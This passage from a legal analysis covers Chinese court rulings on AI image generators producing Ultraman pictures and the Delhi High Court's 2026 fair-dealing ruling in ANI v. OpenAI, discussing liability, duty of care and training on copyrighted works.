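The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024. The defendant's website sold AI image generation through memberships and computing credits. The defendant had not trained a model, and its site passed users' requests to another company's system through a programming interface. When the claimant asked for Ultraman, the site generated images of him, including some that gave him long hair or combined him with the heroine of *Sailor Moon*. The court held that the close likenesses infringed the reproduction right, and that the altered versions infringed the adaptation right because they kept his distinctive features while adding new ones.

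The court treated the website as the infringer, although users had typed the prompts and another company's model had generated the images. It ordered the site to filter requests so that ordinary prompts about Ultraman would no longer produce images of him. It refused to order the site to delete Ultraman from the training data, since the defendant had not trained the model. The claimant had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, about $1,400.

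The court considered the site's duty of care when deciding compensation. The site had no complaints procedure, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. Chinese rules on generative AI services had required some of these steps since 2023. The fees showed that the site was a business, but the court based its finding of infringement on the pictures, so a free site that generated the same pictures of Ultraman would also have infringed.

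Fees played a larger part in the second case, which the Hangzhou Internet Court decided in September 2024 and an appeals court upheld that December. The platform let users upload pictures and train a small add-on to an existing image model. Users trained add-ons on pictures of Ultraman and shared them, which let other people easily generate images of him. The judges held that the platform had not infringed directly, since its users had supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons, but that it was liable for helping them infringe and had to pay 30,000 yuan.

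To decide how much care the platform owed, the judges considered factors including the nature of the service, how famous Ultraman was, how obvious the infringement was, whether the platform had taken reasonable precautions, and how it made money. The platform profited from the generation service that ran on these add-ons, which was a reason to expect more of it. It could easily have noticed Ultraman among its featured content, and it did too little.

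In 2012 China's Supreme People's Court instructed judges to expect a higher duty of care from an online service that profits directly from works its users spread. Advertising tied to a particular work counts as direct profit, but general advertising income and ordinary service fees do not. If judges applied this rule to generators, they would treat a flat subscription and general advertising alike, and would expect more care from an operator that sold advertisements beside Ultraman pictures. Selling credits falls somewhere between, because the user pays for a particular picture, but an Ultraman picture costs the same as any other.

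The Hangzhou judges were more permissive about training. They suggested that a company may train a model on copyrighted works if it does not aim to reproduce their original expression and does not unreasonably harm the owner. An add-on trained only on Ultraman fails the first condition, while a general model trained on billions of pictures might pass. Szpunar and Sag draw much the same distinction from different statutes. It gives companies with general image models more protection for their training than for the images they deliver.

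### India: training as fair dealing

Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, was the first Indian media company to sue OpenAI for copyright infringement (Srivastava, *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*). On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI while the case continues. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes.

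Bansal dealt with training, outputs and whether Indian courts could hear the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026). Prasad (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement* that OpenAI's storage of ANI's works did not infringe. Bansal considered the use fair dealing, according to Kishor's *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* (2026). Fair dealing is India's counterpart to fair use, but it is narrower because the statute names the purposes that qualify, such as research, criticism and reporting current events.

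He also thought that an injunction stopping ChatGPT would harm millions of users, and that developing language models would become uneconomic if companies needed licences from many sources (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). His view differed from that of a government white paper, which had proposed that AI companies pay copyright owners under a compulsory licence.

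The argument that licences cost too much is weaker than it looks, because any business would save money by not paying for its materials, and a compulsory licence would spare companies from negotiating with each owner. The argument that users would lose access is stronger at this early stage, when a judge has to compare the harm of acting with the harm of waiting. It would be a little stronger for a free service that carries advertisements, because more people would lose access, and weaker for a paid generator with fewer users.

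ANI has appealed, arguing that the judge applied something like American fair use when Indian law provides only for fair dealing. The High Court asked OpenAI to respond in September, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). If ANI is right, OpenAI would have to show that training fits one of the purposes the statute names. That would be even harder for the operator of an image generator, because few of its subscribers are doing research or reporting the news.
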